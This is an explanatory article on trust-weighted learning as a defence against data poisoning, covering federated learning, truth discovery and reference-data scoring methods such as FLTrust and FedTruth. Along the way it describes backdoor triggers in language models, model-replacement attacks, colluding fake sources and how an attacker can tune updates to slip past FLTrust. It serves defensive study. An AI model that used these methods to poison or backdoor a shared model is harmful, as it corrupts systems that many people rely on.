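# Trust-weighted learning as a defence against data poisoning

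## What trust-weighted updating is and what it defends against

Trust-weighted updating trains or corrects a machine-learning model on material from many contributors, with each contributor's influence proportional to the system's estimate of their reliability. It is mainly used to defend against data poisoning, in which someone supplies training or reference material chosen to make a model behave wrongly. Systems that learn from the public are vulnerable to this because nobody can check every contribution by hand.

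Suppose a thousand users train a shared spam filter, which stores one number for the phrase "invoice attached". The higher the number, the more the phrase counts towards marking a message as spam. Every evening each user's mail program proposes a change to that number, and the filter adds the average of the proposals. Fake invoices have been going round, so the 950 honest users propose +0.1. The other fifty users are spammers, who propose −2. The average is (950 × 0.1 − 50 × 2) / 1000 = −0.005, so the number goes down although 95% of the users wanted it to go up. Even a single spammer could lower the number by proposing −200, since the average would be about −0.1 if the other 999 users all proposed +0.1.

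The US standards institute NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (2025) records several large-scale attempts to poison Gmail's spam filter around 2016, in which attackers sent millions of emails hoping that later malicious mail would get through. Researchers had already shown the opposite attack, in which spam filled with long runs of words from legitimate emails made the filter block legitimate mail.

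### Sources, trust scores and weights

A source is whoever or whatever supplies data or model updates: a phone, an annotator, a website, a document's publisher, another AI agent. A trust score is a number that estimates how reliable a source is, and a weight is the share of influence the source gets in an update, computed from its trust score. Write $\theta_t$ for the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) at step $t$, $s_i$ for the trust score of source $i$, and $u_i$ for the change that source $i$ proposes. The general update is then

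$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \sum_i w_i u_i, \qquad \text{with, in the simplest case,} \quad w_i = \frac{s_i}{\sum_j s_j}.$$

The new model equals the old model plus an average of the sources' contributions, weighted by each source's trust score. If all the scores are equal, this is the plain average. If the spam filter gives each of the fifty spammers a score of 0.1 and everybody else a score of 1, the change is (95 − 10) / 955, or about +0.089, close to the +0.1 that the honest users proposed.

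Dividing by the total trust means that only relative trust matters. Halving every score leaves the update unchanged, so a round full of doubtful sources moves the model as far as a round of proven ones. A designer who wants low trust to slow learning has to drop the division or divide by a fixed number.

A low weight also shrinks a contribution without capping it. The lone spammer who sent −200 and now has a score of 0.1 can send −2000 to have the same effect as before. Trust weights therefore need to be combined with a limit on the size of each $u_i$, unless the weight is exactly zero.

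The form of $u_i$ depends on the system. When all the data are on one machine, $u_i$ is the training step that source $i$'s examples would produce, and the weight multiplies those examples' share of the error that training tries to reduce. Murphy, Roedig and colleagues (2023), in *Towards trust-based data weighting in machine learning*, examined this arrangement for data that reach a learner from many devices, over different protocols and security schemes. They used trust metadata to help set the data's weight, tested the method on well-known datasets for linear regression and classification, and reported a benefit from including trust. They present the work as a feasibility test.

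### What the attacker is after, and where poison gets in

Some attackers want to make a model worse at everything. The crude method is label flipping, which means supplying examples with wrong labels, and NIST notes that it may require poisoning a large percentage of the examples. Other attackers want the model to give wrong answers on a few chosen cases and behave normally on the rest. NIST calls these targeted attacks "notoriously challenging to defend against" and cites an impossibility result for defences against attacks on a whole subpopulation of inputs.

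A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger chosen by the attacker. In the first published case, BadNets in 2017, researchers added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels, and the trained classifier then put any image with the patch into the class they had picked. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) describes triggers for language models as slight as the letters "cf" added to a sentence, or a change of syntax. It also sets out how researchers judge such attacks. An effective backdoor has both a high attack success rate, which is the share of test cases in which the model does what the attacker wanted, and high clean performance, which is how well the model does on inputs that nobody has tampered with.

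The attacker's aim matters for trust scores because it determines what evidence the learner will have. If a source does general damage, the learner can detect it because accuracy rises when the source is left out. A source that plants a backdoor may leave ordinary accuracy unchanged, so a trust score based on ordinary accuracy would rate it as honest. Checking labels isn't enough either, because in a clean-label attack every label looks correct to a human. According to NIST, such attacks typically need more poisoned examples, which helps the defender somewhat.

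Poison can enter through the training data. NIST reports a case at VirusTotal, a service that classifies malware, where somebody submitted similar but not identical samples of a ransomware family through a virus-sharing platform and caused the service to misclassify that family. It can also enter through model updates, in systems where participants send in changes to the model and keep their data to themselves; the attacker then edits the numbers directly. Liang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Federated Learning Poisoning Attacks and Defenses*, call this model poisoning and, citing earlier work, rate it the more serious threat of the two. (Fendley and colleagues use the same phrase for something else, an attacker who trains a poisoned model and hands it over finished.)

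The last route for an attack is through documents that a model reads when it answers. A system that looks up web pages before replying can repeat a planted falsehood even though its parameters haven't changed. The sum above still loosely describes this case if the answer replaces $\theta$ and each document's influence on the answer replaces $u_i$. Indirect prompt injection is a closely related attack in which the planted document contains instructions to the model. The OECD, summarising NIST's taxonomy, lists it among the attacks on generative AI.

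### One round of federated learning

Much of the work on trust weights concerns federated learning, in which clients compute model updates on their own data and a server combines them. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google introduced the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016) for use on phones, whose photos and typed messages are too private or too bulky to collect.

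In each round the server picks a random fraction of the clients and sends them the current model. Each client trains that model for one or more passes over its own data and returns the result, while the data stay on the device. The server then averages the returned models. Client $k$ counts in proportion to $n_k$, its number of training examples, out of the total $n$ for the clients taking part:

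$$\theta_{t+1} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\,\theta^k_{t+1} = \theta_t + \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\left(\theta^k_{t+1} - \theta_t\right).$$

The right-hand side is the general update with the amount of data in place of the trust score. McMahan and colleagues wanted to reduce communication, and letting clients train for longer between rounds cut the number of rounds by a factor of 10 to 100. They left clients that send corrupted updates out of scope. Since the server never sees the data, it would ordinarily also have to rely on each client to report $n_k$ truthfully.

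An attacker can exploit averaging by scaling up a client's update. Suppose the attacker controls a client with a hundredth of the data and wants the shared model to become $\theta^*$. The client returns $\theta_t + 100(\theta^* - \theta_t)$. The server multiplies the difference from the current model by 1/100, so the new model lands close to $\theta^*$ if the honest clients are proposing only small changes, as they tend to late in training. NIST calls this model replacement or model boosting. Liang and colleagues describe an attack of this kind in which a single malicious client made the model misclassify a chosen target without affecting its other classifications. The attacker had to take part in every round to maintain the effect. NIST says that most such backdoors fade once the compromised clients stop participating regularly, so detecting an attacker late is still useful.

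Damaging a model's overall performance usually takes more malicious clients. NIST refers to a large percentage of clients, though Liang and colleagues cite an experiment in which 15% were enough to corrupt a model trained on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits.

The same setting makes honest clients hard to recognise. McMahan and colleagues assume that one user's data will not resemble the population's. Somebody who types in a rare dialect will send updates unlike other users', so a server that lowers its trust in unusual updates will reduce that user's influence as well as the attacker's.

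### Scoring a source and scoring an example

Trust weighting has two main alternatives. Robust aggregation combines updates using a rule such as the median, which limits how far a minority of bad updates can shift the result. Data sanitisation removes suspicious examples before training. One early method adds each example in turn and drops it if the model's accuracy falls.

That method judges examples one at a time, whereas a trust score is based on everything a source has sent. Suppose a careful annotator gets 5% of labels wrong and a dishonest one falsifies 20%. A single wrong label is weak evidence of which annotator is dishonest. After 200 labels, the expected counts of wrong labels are 10 and 40, and the actual counts will very rarely be close enough to confuse the two. However, a trust score doesn't separate a source's good examples from its bad ones. Lowering the dishonest annotator's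 weight also discards most of the value of 160 correct labels, and a high score for a reputable website gives a poisoned page on it the same trust as the good pages. A learner can score both individual examples and sources.

Scoring a source requires a source label, a lasting mark that links its contributions. Annotators with accounts have one, as do websites with domain names and clients that must identify themselves to a server. But the label is often missing. McMahan and colleagues describe a privacy advantage of plain averaging: the server doesn't need to know where an update came from, so updates can travel without identifying metadata over an anonymising network such as Tor. A server that accepts updates anonymously can't keep trust scores. Text that people copy from site to site has a less useful label, because the domain shows who hosts it but not necessarily who wrote it. And where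 new accounts are easy to create, an attacker can run many apparent sources at once, which researchers call Sybil identities.

### Selective trust in people

Psychologists studied this problem in people long before it arose with machines. Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, gave Yale students identical articles attributed to different sources. They attributed an article on atomic submarines, for instance, either to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer (rated trustworthy by 94% of the students) or to the Soviet newspaper Pravda (1%). The students learned the facts equally well from credible and non-credible sources, but across four topics, opinion moved towards the article in a net 23.0% of cases when the source was credible and 6.6% when it was not.

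Four weeks later the gap had gone. Agreement with the credible sources had fallen to roughly 12% and agreement with the others had risen to roughly 14%, based on adding up the published changes. Hovland and Weiss suggest that readers remembered the content but no longer spontaneously connected it with its source. The main analysis covers only 61 students, but it offers builders a practical warning that a discount for a bad source lasts only as long as the label stays attached to the material.

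*Epistemic Vigilance* (Sperber, Clément and colleagues, 2010) argues that people have mental mechanisms for guarding against misinformation. It distinguishes judging whom to believe from judging what to believe, and holds that a reliable informant must be both competent and benevolent, on the topic and in the circumstances at hand. A single trust score combines competence and benevolence, so a careless annotator and a lying one may get the same low score, even though only the liar will change tactics in response to it.

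Selective trust starts early, though how early depends on the task. In *Trust in Testimony*, 3- and 4-year-olds heard one informant name objects correctly and another name them wrongly. Only the children who could consistently say which was which then learned new words selectively from the accurate one. *The role of epistemic and social characteristics in children's selective trust* (2020) pooled 51 studies of children aged 3 to 6 and found medium-to-large effects in favour of knowledgeable informants. Finer distinctions come later. *Are children's judgments of another's accuracy linked to their metacognitive confidence judgments?* reported four studies with 374 children and found no evidence that 4-year-olds picked out informants who were only relatively more accurate. According to *Investigating Sensitivity to Shared Information and Personal Experience*, it is also less clear whether young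 children notice when informants depend on one another. Learning systems have the same difficulty with collusion, where several sources jointly choose their contributions to mislead the learner.

### What a builder has to decide

The formula doesn't specify where the trust scores come from. One option is reference data, a small dataset, presumed clean, that the learner uses to judge sources (some papers call it the root dataset). Scores can also come from a source's track record, its agreement with other sources, or credentials from outside the system. Agreement takes little compute to measure but fails badly when sources collude. The builder must then decide how to turn scores into weights, whether a doubtful source keeps a little influence or none, and how large a change any one source may propose.

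Trust scores also have to change as evidence comes in. Slow updates leave the learner open to the on-off attack, in which a source behaves well to gain trust, then attacks, and possibly repeats the cycle, but with fast updates an honest source can lose its trusted status over one bad batch.

Tests can easily make a defence look stronger than it is. A defence that stops earlier attacks may do nothing against an adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of that defence. NIST cites a team that built adaptive attacks against 13 published defences in a related field, protecting trained models from manipulated inputs, and got past all of them.

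## How much a report should count, given who made it

Suppose a claim has two possible answers, A and B, and a source that is right with probability $r$ reports A. If A is true, the chance of that report was $r$. If B is true, it was $1-r$. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then multiplies the odds of A by $r/(1-r)$. Independent sources each multiply the odds by their own factor, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

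$$\ln\frac{P(A\mid\text{reports})}{P(B\mid\text{reports})}=\ln\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}+\sum_{i\text{ says }A}w_i-\sum_{i\text{ says }B}w_i,\qquad w_i=\ln\frac{r_i}{1-r_i}.$$

The ideal weight is therefore the logarithm of the source's odds of being right. A source that guesses ($r=0.5$) gets zero weight, and one that is usually wrong gets a negative weight, because its report is evidence for the other answer. These weights differ a lot from weights proportional to $r$. A source with $r=0.9$ gets 2.20 and one with $r=0.6$ gets 0.41, so the better source counts more than five times as much, although it is only 1.5 times as accurate.

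Berend and Kontorovich credit the rule to Nitzan and Paroush in *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (2013). Nitzan and Paroush showed in 1982 that no other way of combining the votes makes fewer errors. Their proof assumes that both answers are equally likely beforehand, that the accuracies are known and that the sources err independently. Berend and Kontorovich also show that the chance of a wrong verdict is at most $e^{-\Phi/2}$, where $\Phi$ is the sum of $(r_i-\tfrac12)w_i$ over all sources. A source with $r=0.9$ adds 0.88 to $\Phi$ and one with $r=0.6$ adds 0.04, so about 22 of the weaker sources lower the bound as much as one of the stronger.

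A builder has to estimate $r$, and the formula can give badly wrong weights when a source's record is short. A source that has answered once, correctly, has an estimated $r$ of 1 and therefore an infinite weight. For such cases Berend and Kontorovich analyse another weight, the estimated accuracy minus one half, which is bounded but can't make full use of one outstanding source.

The rule is still in use. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) derives it for combining the answers of several language models, and proves that a plain majority vote is optimal when all of them are equally accurate. *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (2026) uses the version for questions with $m$ possible wrong answers, $w=\ln\frac{m\,r}{1-r}$. With ten possible wrong answers, a source that is right 20% of the time still gets a positive weight, because the errors of independent sources are scattered over the ten, which isn't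 true of colluding sources.

### Six reports or one

Suppose A and B start out equally likely. One source with $r=0.9$ says A, and six sources with $r=0.6$ say B. If the six are independent, the odds of A to B are 9 to $1.5^6 \approx 11.4$, and the probability of A is about 0.44. If all six copied the same origin, which is right 60% of the time, they count as one source, the odds are 9 to 1.5, and the probability of A is about 0.86.

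The six sources' accuracy is the same in both cases. Reliability and independence are separate quantities, so a learner that has measured every $r$ perfectly can still be far off if it miscounts the independent reports. A coordinated attacker exploits this, because six mediocre accounts can outvote a good source as long as the learner treats them as independent.

False reports can also spread across many sources without an attacker. *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents*, by Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues, cites a premature obituary of Steve Jobs and a "second bankruptcy" of United Airlines.

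### Estimating reliability without the right answers

So far the accuracies have been given. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, dealt with medical records, where several observers may record different things about a patient and nobody knows the true response. They estimated each observer's error rates anyway, by alternating between two steps:

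1. Given the current accuracies, compute how probable each answer is.
2. Given those probabilities, set each source's accuracy to the share of its answers that are probably right, and go back to step 1.

In the full model, each source has a table of error rates, one for every combination of true and reported answer. The simplified version used here, called the one-coin model in *A Technical Survey on Statistical Modelling and Design Methods for Crowdsourcing* (2018), has a single $r$ per source. The survey notes that the procedure finds only a locally best solution, so the starting point matters. According to *Statistical and Computational Guarantees of Lloyd's Algorithm and its Variants* (2016), the usual starting point is a majority vote with equal weights.

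Take five sources and four yes/no claims, and start every source at 0.80.

| | Claim 1 | Claim 2 | Claim 3 | Claim 4 | Score after round 1 | Score after round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source 1 | yes | no | yes | no | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Source 2 | yes | no | yes | no | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Source 3 | no | no | yes | yes | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| Source 4 | yes | yes | yes | yes | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| Source 5 | yes | no | no | yes | 0.70 | 0.61 |

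In round 1 all the weights are equal, at $\ln 4$. Claims 1, 2 and 3 each split four to one, which gives the majority answer a probability of 0.985. Claim 4 splits three to two, so "yes" gets 0.80. Source 1 agreed with the majority on the first three claims and disagreed on claim 4, so its new score is (0.985 + 0.985 + 0.985 + 0.20) / 4 = 0.79. Source 3 agreed with the majority on claims 2, 3 and 4 but was the only source to disagree on claim 1, which lowers its score more, to (0.015 + 0.985 + 0.985 + 0.80) / 4 = 0.70.

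In round 2, sources 1 and 2 have a weight of 1.32 each and the other three 0.83 each. The weights on claim 4 total 2.63 for "no" and 2.49 for "yes", so the verdict changes to "no", with a probability of 0.54. A third round raises that probability to 0.91. If the rounds continue, the scores of sources 1 and 2 approach 1 and the other scores approach 0.5.

If "no" is the truth, this is impressive, because three careless sources happened to make the same mistake and the iteration still reached the right answer using only the pattern of agreement on other claims.

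### Why agreement can't identify the honest side

Now suppose the true answer to claim 4 is "yes". Sources 3, 4 and 5 are honest people who made one mistake each. Sources 1 and 2 belong to an attacker, who answered three claims truthfully to appear reliable and then lied with both accounts on the fourth. The table hasn't changed, so neither have the scores, and the iteration overturns the majority's correct answer, which a plain vote would have kept.

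The iteration favours the first story because the Dawid-Skene model assumes that the sources' responses are independent once the true answer is fixed. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) identifies this as the model's key assumption. With the best-fitting accuracies for each story, the table is about 19 times more probable under the first than under the second. If sources 1 and 2 count as one source, it is only about twice as probable. *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) warns more generally that the Dawid-Skene estimator is sensitive to a wrong model, whereas majority voting is robust.

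If the colluders are in the majority, voting fails too, and iterating makes the result worse. Suppose three of the five sources collude, telling the truth on claims 1 and 2 and the same lie on claims 3 and 4, while the two honest sources get all four right. The colluders score 0.90 and the honest sources 0.60 after one round, and 0.998 and 0.501 after two. The honest sources then have almost no weight, so the colluders decide the next claim. If the colluders had lied on all four claims, the honest sources' scores would have dropped to 0.2 and then to 0.001, and the iteration would count honest reports as evidence for the opposite answer.

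More data of the same kind can't show which sources are right. If we reverse every answer in any proposed set of true answers and replace each source's accuracy $r$ with $1-r$, every report is exactly as probable as before, so choosing between the two versions requires information or assumptions beyond the reports.

*On the Impossibility of Convex Inference in Human Computation* (2014) lists three assumptions that researchers typically add to make the choice. They may assume that every source is right at least half the time, that the average source is, or that one particular source is. Attackers who mostly lie violate the first. The second comes close to assuming an honest majority, as do many formal guarantees for learning from hostile sources. Anyone who can easily create accounts can make this assumption false. The third is more promising because it uses knowledge from outside the table.

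But even the third assumption rules out only the mirror image. In the example with three colluders, the honest sources ended at 0.501, which is consistent with one of them being right at least half the time. The colluders had broken the independence assumption, and to catch them the learner needs the truth about some of the claims they lied on.

The learner may need only a few judgments of its own. *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (2016) covers the case where most workers are unreliable, can collude and know exactly how the reliable ones behave. The learner's judgments can be noisy, and the number it needs depends on the fraction of reliable workers and the accuracy wanted, not on the size of the crowd. The guarantee requires the reliable workers to agree with the learner on average and to make independent errors.

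*Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) also doesn't assume an honest majority. With $K$ possible labels, it requires more than $K^2$ distinct honest annotators, so five could be enough for a yes/no task, however many adversaries there are. But it too relies on additional information, and it assumes that the adversaries haven't seen the honest annotators' responses. An attacker who can read other people's product reviews or web pages before writing his own can violate that assumption.

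The learner's choice of which claims to check also matters. *Multicategory Crowdsourcing Accounting for Plurality in Worker Skill and Intention* (2013) recommends probe tasks, whose answers the learner knows in advance. It also describes "crafty" adversaries, who give wrong answers only on the harder tasks they could have solved. Such workers would have a perfect record if the probes were all easy.

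### Detecting copies on the web

Another way to break the symmetry is to look for signs that sources depend on one another. Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2009), in *Integrating Conflicting Data*, did this for truth discovery, the study of how to decide which of many conflicting web sources to believe. They observed that because there is only one right value and usually many wrong ones, two independent sources will rarely give the same false value.

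A shared false value is much stronger evidence of copying than a shared true one. A test on bookshop listings used three assumptions: sources err 20% of the time, each item has 100 possible false values, and copiers copy 80% of what they publish. Two sources are then only 1.2 times as likely to share a true value if one copied the other, but 400 times as likely to share a false one. For a yes/no claim, which has only one possible false value, the same formula reduces the factor of 400 to about four, so copy detection works much better on names and dates than on verdicts.

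Their algorithm discounts a report in proportion to the probability that it was copied. In the earlier example with six weak sources, if each source had a 5% chance of having copied from each earlier one, the six votes would count as 5.3, which is enough to put A narrowly ahead.

They illustrate the method with five sources that list the employers of five researchers. One source gets all five right, and two others have copied a third, with some errors. Plain voting gets three researchers' employers wrong. Weighting sources by accuracy without detecting copying reinforces the mistakes, because the copied source and one of its copiers are rated the most accurate. With copy detection, the algorithm finds all the right employers by the fourth round, and its final scores are 0.97 for the correct source and 0.40, 0.40 and 0.21 for the copying group.

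However, copy detection has to run from the first round. Otherwise a heavily copied source wins the first vote, its false values pass for true ones, and its copiers then seem to share only true values. Detecting copies requires some idea of which values are false, so this method is also partly circular.

The bookshop data covered 877 shops and 1,263 books, and the researchers checked the authors of 100 books against the covers:

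| Method | Share of author lists correct |
|---|---|
| Plain voting | 0.71 |
| Accuracy weights only | 0.79 |
| Copy detection only | 0.83 |
| Both | 0.87 |

Copy detection helped more than accuracy weighting. In a simulation where 80% of the sources were copiers, accuracy weights without copy detection did worse than plain voting.

They also attacked their own system. Against 25 ordinary sources, a thousand falsifiers who only copied a ringleader couldn't change any true values. But four could change one if the ringleader was accurate about everything else and the copiers filled in a fifth of their other values at random. Changing five values this way took more than 700 falsifiers. When falsifiers copied only half the time and made no attempt at accuracy, it took no more than 100 of them to change 50 values.

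Google applied truth discovery to the whole web. In *Knowledge-Based Trust*, Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues (2015) took 2.8 billion facts that software had extracted from web pages, such as Barack Obama's nationality, and ran much the same loop as in the table above, starting every source at 0.8. The extraction software introduced far more errors than the pages contained, so their model also estimates whether a page really contained the fact, so that a site doesn't lose trust over an extraction error. It produced trust scores for 119 million pages.

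Sites' trust scores often differed from their popularity. The team examined 100 sites that scored above 0.9 and judged 85 of them trustworthy. Only 20 of those 85 ranked highly on PageRank, Google's measure of how well linked a page is. Of 15 popular gossip sites, 14 were in the top 15% by PageRank, but all 15 were in the bottom half for trust.

The most useful result for a defender is the improvement from choosing better starting scores. When the team set them from Freebase, a database of facts, instead of using 0.8 for everybody, the area under the precision-recall curve, a standard measure of how well the system ranks true facts above false ones, rose from 0.44 to 0.69. No other change to the method made nearly as much difference. However, Freebase also supplied many of the labels used to check the results, so the gain may be smaller on facts it doesn't cover.

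The system treated websites as independent because detecting copying among billions of sources was still an open problem. Sites that repeated one another's falsehoods could therefore raise one another's scores, the weakness the 2009 work had set out to fix. Later researchers studied attacks on truth discovery itself. In *Data Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Crowdsourcing Systems* (2021), malicious workers supply values intended to shift the combined answer.

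### Truth discovery applied to model updates

A model update in federated learning is a long list of numbers, so it can't be marked right or wrong like a yes-or-no answer. In *Identifying the Truth of Global Model*, Ebron, Zhang and Yang adapt the idea by treating the best overall update as the unknown truth and each client's update as a report of it. Their method, FedTruth, needs no reference data. The server starts with the plain average of the updates, gives less weight to those far from it, and recomputes the average. It repeats these steps until the average settles, which takes 5 to 40 passes.

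In one version of FedTruth, an update's weight is inversely proportional to its distance from the current average. In the spam filter example from the previous section, 950 honest users propose +0.1 and fifty spammers propose −2, so the average is −0.005. The spammers are 19 times as far from that average as the honest users, so each gets a nineteenth of an honest user's weight. The new average is +0.094, and a second pass brings it to almost exactly +0.1. With ordinary straight-line distance, this loop is Weiszfeld's algorithm, which finds the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates. This version of FedTruth is therefore both a trust-weighting scheme and a form of robust aggregation.

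In the main experiments, ten clients per round trained an image classifier on handwritten digits. Up to four clients were hostile, and most of each client's data came from a single digit. When three clients multiplied their updates by ten, FedTruth was unaffected. With four, it learned more slowly but still reached 80% accuracy after 100 rounds, while plain averaging failed with only two. Three competing defences, including FLTrust, which does use reference data, withstood four attackers without slowing down.

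FedTruth did relatively better against backdoors. With three hostile clients, the attack success rate ended below 10% for two kinds of backdoor. In one of these tests, where the attackers mixed unusual images of digits into their training data, the rate was about 20% with FLTrust and above 40% with the median. FedTruth took about 5 seconds to combine 1,000 updates, while FLAME, another defence that works without reference data, took 825 seconds.

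No single measure of distance was best in every test. Measures based only on an update's direction did best against a distributed backdoor but failed against the enlarged updates, whose direction is normal. With an even blend of direction and straight-line distance, the model didn't train properly in the backdoor test.

Ebron and colleagues also offer a proof that FedTruth resists any hostile minority. But the proof uses only that the weights are shares adding up to 1, so it would also apply to the plain average, which a single huge update can move any distance. The evidence for FedTruth therefore comes from the experiments.

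The FedTruth paper acknowledges that an attacker with more than half the clients can dominate the result, just as colluders took over the table of claims. Its experiments fixed the number of hostile clients per round, but a real server picks clients at random. If it picks ten per round from a large population that is 30% hostile, about one round in 21 will have a hostile majority. FedTruth computes its weights afresh each round, so attackers can't build up trust in advance, but it also doesn't take into account who misbehaved in the previous round.

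## Scoring sources against a small trusted dataset

Comparing sources with one another fails when the dishonest ones are numerous or well coordinated. If the learner instead compares each source with a small trusted dataset that the attacker didn't supply, a source can get a low score even if most other sources agree with it. The learner can score a source's data before training or, in federated learning, its model updates during training.

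### Comparing data with data

Suppose a company wants to classify reviews of a book as positive or negative. Its staff have checked 100 reviews, and it has thousands more from sources nobody has checked. Training only on the 100 would waste most of the data, but training on everything would include bad data from the worst sources. Konstantinov and Lampert (2019), in *Robust Learning from Untrusted Sources*, devised a method between these extremes that chooses a weight for each source.

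They measure trust by the discrepancy between a source and the reference data. Take every predictor the learner could end up with, such as every linear classifier, and compute its error rate on the source's data and on the reference data. The discrepancy $d_i$ of source $i$ is the largest gap between the two:

$$d_i=\max_{h}\left|\text{err}_i(h)-\text{err}_{\text{ref}}(h)\right|.$$

If a source sends ordinary reviews with every label reversed, a predictor that is wrong on 10% of the reference data will be wrong on about 90% of the source's data, so the discrepancy is at least 0.8. If each predictor has about the same error rate on both datasets, the discrepancy is close to zero, and the source's data are about as useful as more reference data.

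Trying every predictor is impossible, but when the task has only two labels, the learner can find the discrepancy by training a classifier. It reverses all the source's labels and trains on the reversed data and the reference data together, giving both datasets equal weight. If the source was honest, the reversed labels contradict the reference labels, so no classifier can fit both. But a classifier can fit both well if the source had already reversed its labels, because the second reversal corrects them. The discrepancy is one minus the sum of the best classifier's error rates on the two datasets. Finding the best classifier exactly is hard, so Konstantinov and Lampert approximate it.

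They also prove a bound on the error of the final model. With high probability, that error exceeds the lowest error any available predictor could achieve by no more than the sum of three terms. One depends on how flexible the predictors are, and the weights hardly affect it. Another is twice the weighted average of the discrepancies. The last one grows when the weight is concentrated on few examples, because a model trained on few examples picks up their accidents. The method chooses weights that make the last two terms small:

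$$\min_{w}\ \sum_i w_i d_i+\lambda\sqrt{\sum_i\frac{w_i^2}{n_i}},\qquad w_i\ge 0,\quad \sum_i w_i=1,$$

where $n_i$ is the number of examples from source $i$. The first part favours sources that resemble the reference data, and the second favours spreading the weight over many examples. The parameter $\lambda$ sets the balance, and the learner picks it by testing several values on the reference data.

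The solution has a simple form. Each weight is proportional to $n_i\max(0,\,c-d_i)$, where $c$ is a cutoff that rises with $\lambda$. A source whose discrepancy is above the cutoff gets nothing, and below it the trust score is the distance to the cutoff. Take three sources with 100 examples each and discrepancies of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6:

| $\lambda$ | Source with 0.1 | Source with 0.2 | Source with 0.6 |
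|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| very large | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

As $\lambda$ goes to zero, all the weight goes to the source closest to the reference data. If the reference data are one of the sources, the model is then trained on them alone. As $\lambda$ goes to infinity, each source's weight becomes proportional to its number of examples, which is the same as merging all the data.

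The formula has two weaknesses. First, an attacker whose discrepancy is below the cutoff gains influence by sending more examples, even near-copies. Second, a small amount of poison barely changes the discrepancy. If a source tampers with 1% of its examples, any predictor's error rate on that source changes by at most one percentage point, and so does the discrepancy. With 100 reference examples, the measured error rate of a single predictor that is wrong 30% of the time typically varies by four or five points by chance, so a source that hides a backdoor in 1% of its data would look clean.

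### Results on reviews and animal pictures

The first tests used customer reviews of 957 Amazon products. For each product, the learner had 100 reference reviews of that product and 100 reviews of each of the other products. The method misclassified 28.9% of the test reviews, compared with 30.1% for training on the reference reviews alone and 31.2% for training on all the reviews merged together. Three methods that combined separately trained models by taking a median did worse still, at 32.5% to 32.9%. The method's gains were small, but the tests involved no attack. The only problem was that reviews of one product, such as a USB drive, are a poor guide to opinions of a very different one, such as a novel.

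In the other set of tests, Konstantinov and Lampert divided 37,322 animal pictures into 60 groups of 500 and a test set. One group served as reference data and the other 59 as sources. They corrupted some of the sources in one of six ways, which included shuffling the labels, giving every picture the same label and blurring the pictures. Each task was to recognise one of 85 attributes, such as whether the animal is black, so there were 510 combinations of attribute and corruption. They counted a difference as significant if the error bars from 100 runs didn't overlap.

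| Corrupted sources (of 59) | Better than merging all data | Better than the component-wise median | Better than reference data alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 115 of 510 | 179 | 505 |
| 30 | 370 | 432 | 487 |
| 50 | 468 | 502 | 442 |
| 59 | 484 | 497 | 0 |

In nearly all the other cases the methods tied. The method did significantly worse in only one of its comparisons with seven alternatives. When all 59 sources were corrupt, it matched training on the reference data alone, which is the best any method could do.

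The benefit depended on the kind of damage. With ten corrupt sources that labelled every picture the same way, the method beat merging on 61 of the 85 attributes, but with ten sources of blurred pictures it beat merging on none, because ordinary training coped with the blur. All six corruptions were fixed in advance, so the experiments show that the method handles bad data from a majority of sources but don't test it against an attacker who shapes the data to keep the discrepancy low.

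### Comparing updates with the server's own update

In federated learning the server usually can't see the clients' data. Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, which they presented at a security conference in February 2021, score the model updates instead. In each round:

1. The server trains the current model on its reference data, just as a client would on its own data, and obtains an update $u_0$.
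2. It computes the cosine similarity between each client's update $u_i$ and $u_0$. This is 1 if the two point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The client's trust score $s_i$ is the cosine, or zero if the cosine is negative.
3. It stretches or shrinks each client's update to the same length as $u_0$.
4. It averages the resized updates, weighted by trust score, and adds the average to the model.

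In symbols, with a step size $\alpha$,

$$s_i=\max\left(0,\frac{u_i\cdot u_0}{\|u_i\|\,\|u_0\|}\right),\qquad \theta_{t+1}=\theta_t+\alpha\,\frac{\sum_i s_i\,\frac{\|u_0\|}{\|u_i\|}\,u_i}{\sum_i s_i}.$$

Here is a round for a model with only two parameters, where the server's update is (1, 0):

| Client | Update sent | Cosine | Trust score | Resized update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.8 | 0.8 | (0.8, 0.6) |
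| Honest | (0.6, −0.8) | 0.6 | 0.6 | (0.6, −0.8) |
| Malicious | (−10, 0) | −1 | 0 | none |
| Malicious | (3, 4) | 0.6 | 0.6 | (0.6, 0.8) |

Plain averaging gives (−1.4, 0.95), which moves the model backwards. FLTrust gives (0.68, 0.24). The two honest clients alone would have given (0.71, 0), so the attack barely slows progress in the server's direction but still pushes the model sideways.

FLTrust completely removes the client that sent (−10, 0). It can't distinguish the client that sent (3, 4) from the second honest client, because both point 53 degrees away from the server's update, on opposite sides. If the attacker submits ten copies of (3, 4), the result is about (0.62, 0.65), and with more copies it approaches (0.6, 0.8). An attacker whose update partly aligns with the server's can therefore gain influence by submitting more copies, so FLTrust needs a separate limit on the copies'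 total weight, which the next section covers.

An attacker's best direction is a compromise, because pointing further sideways does more damage per unit of weight but lowers the trust score. If there are many other clients in the round, a single attacker's sideways push is greatest at 45 degrees. As the number of copies grows, the best direction moves further sideways.

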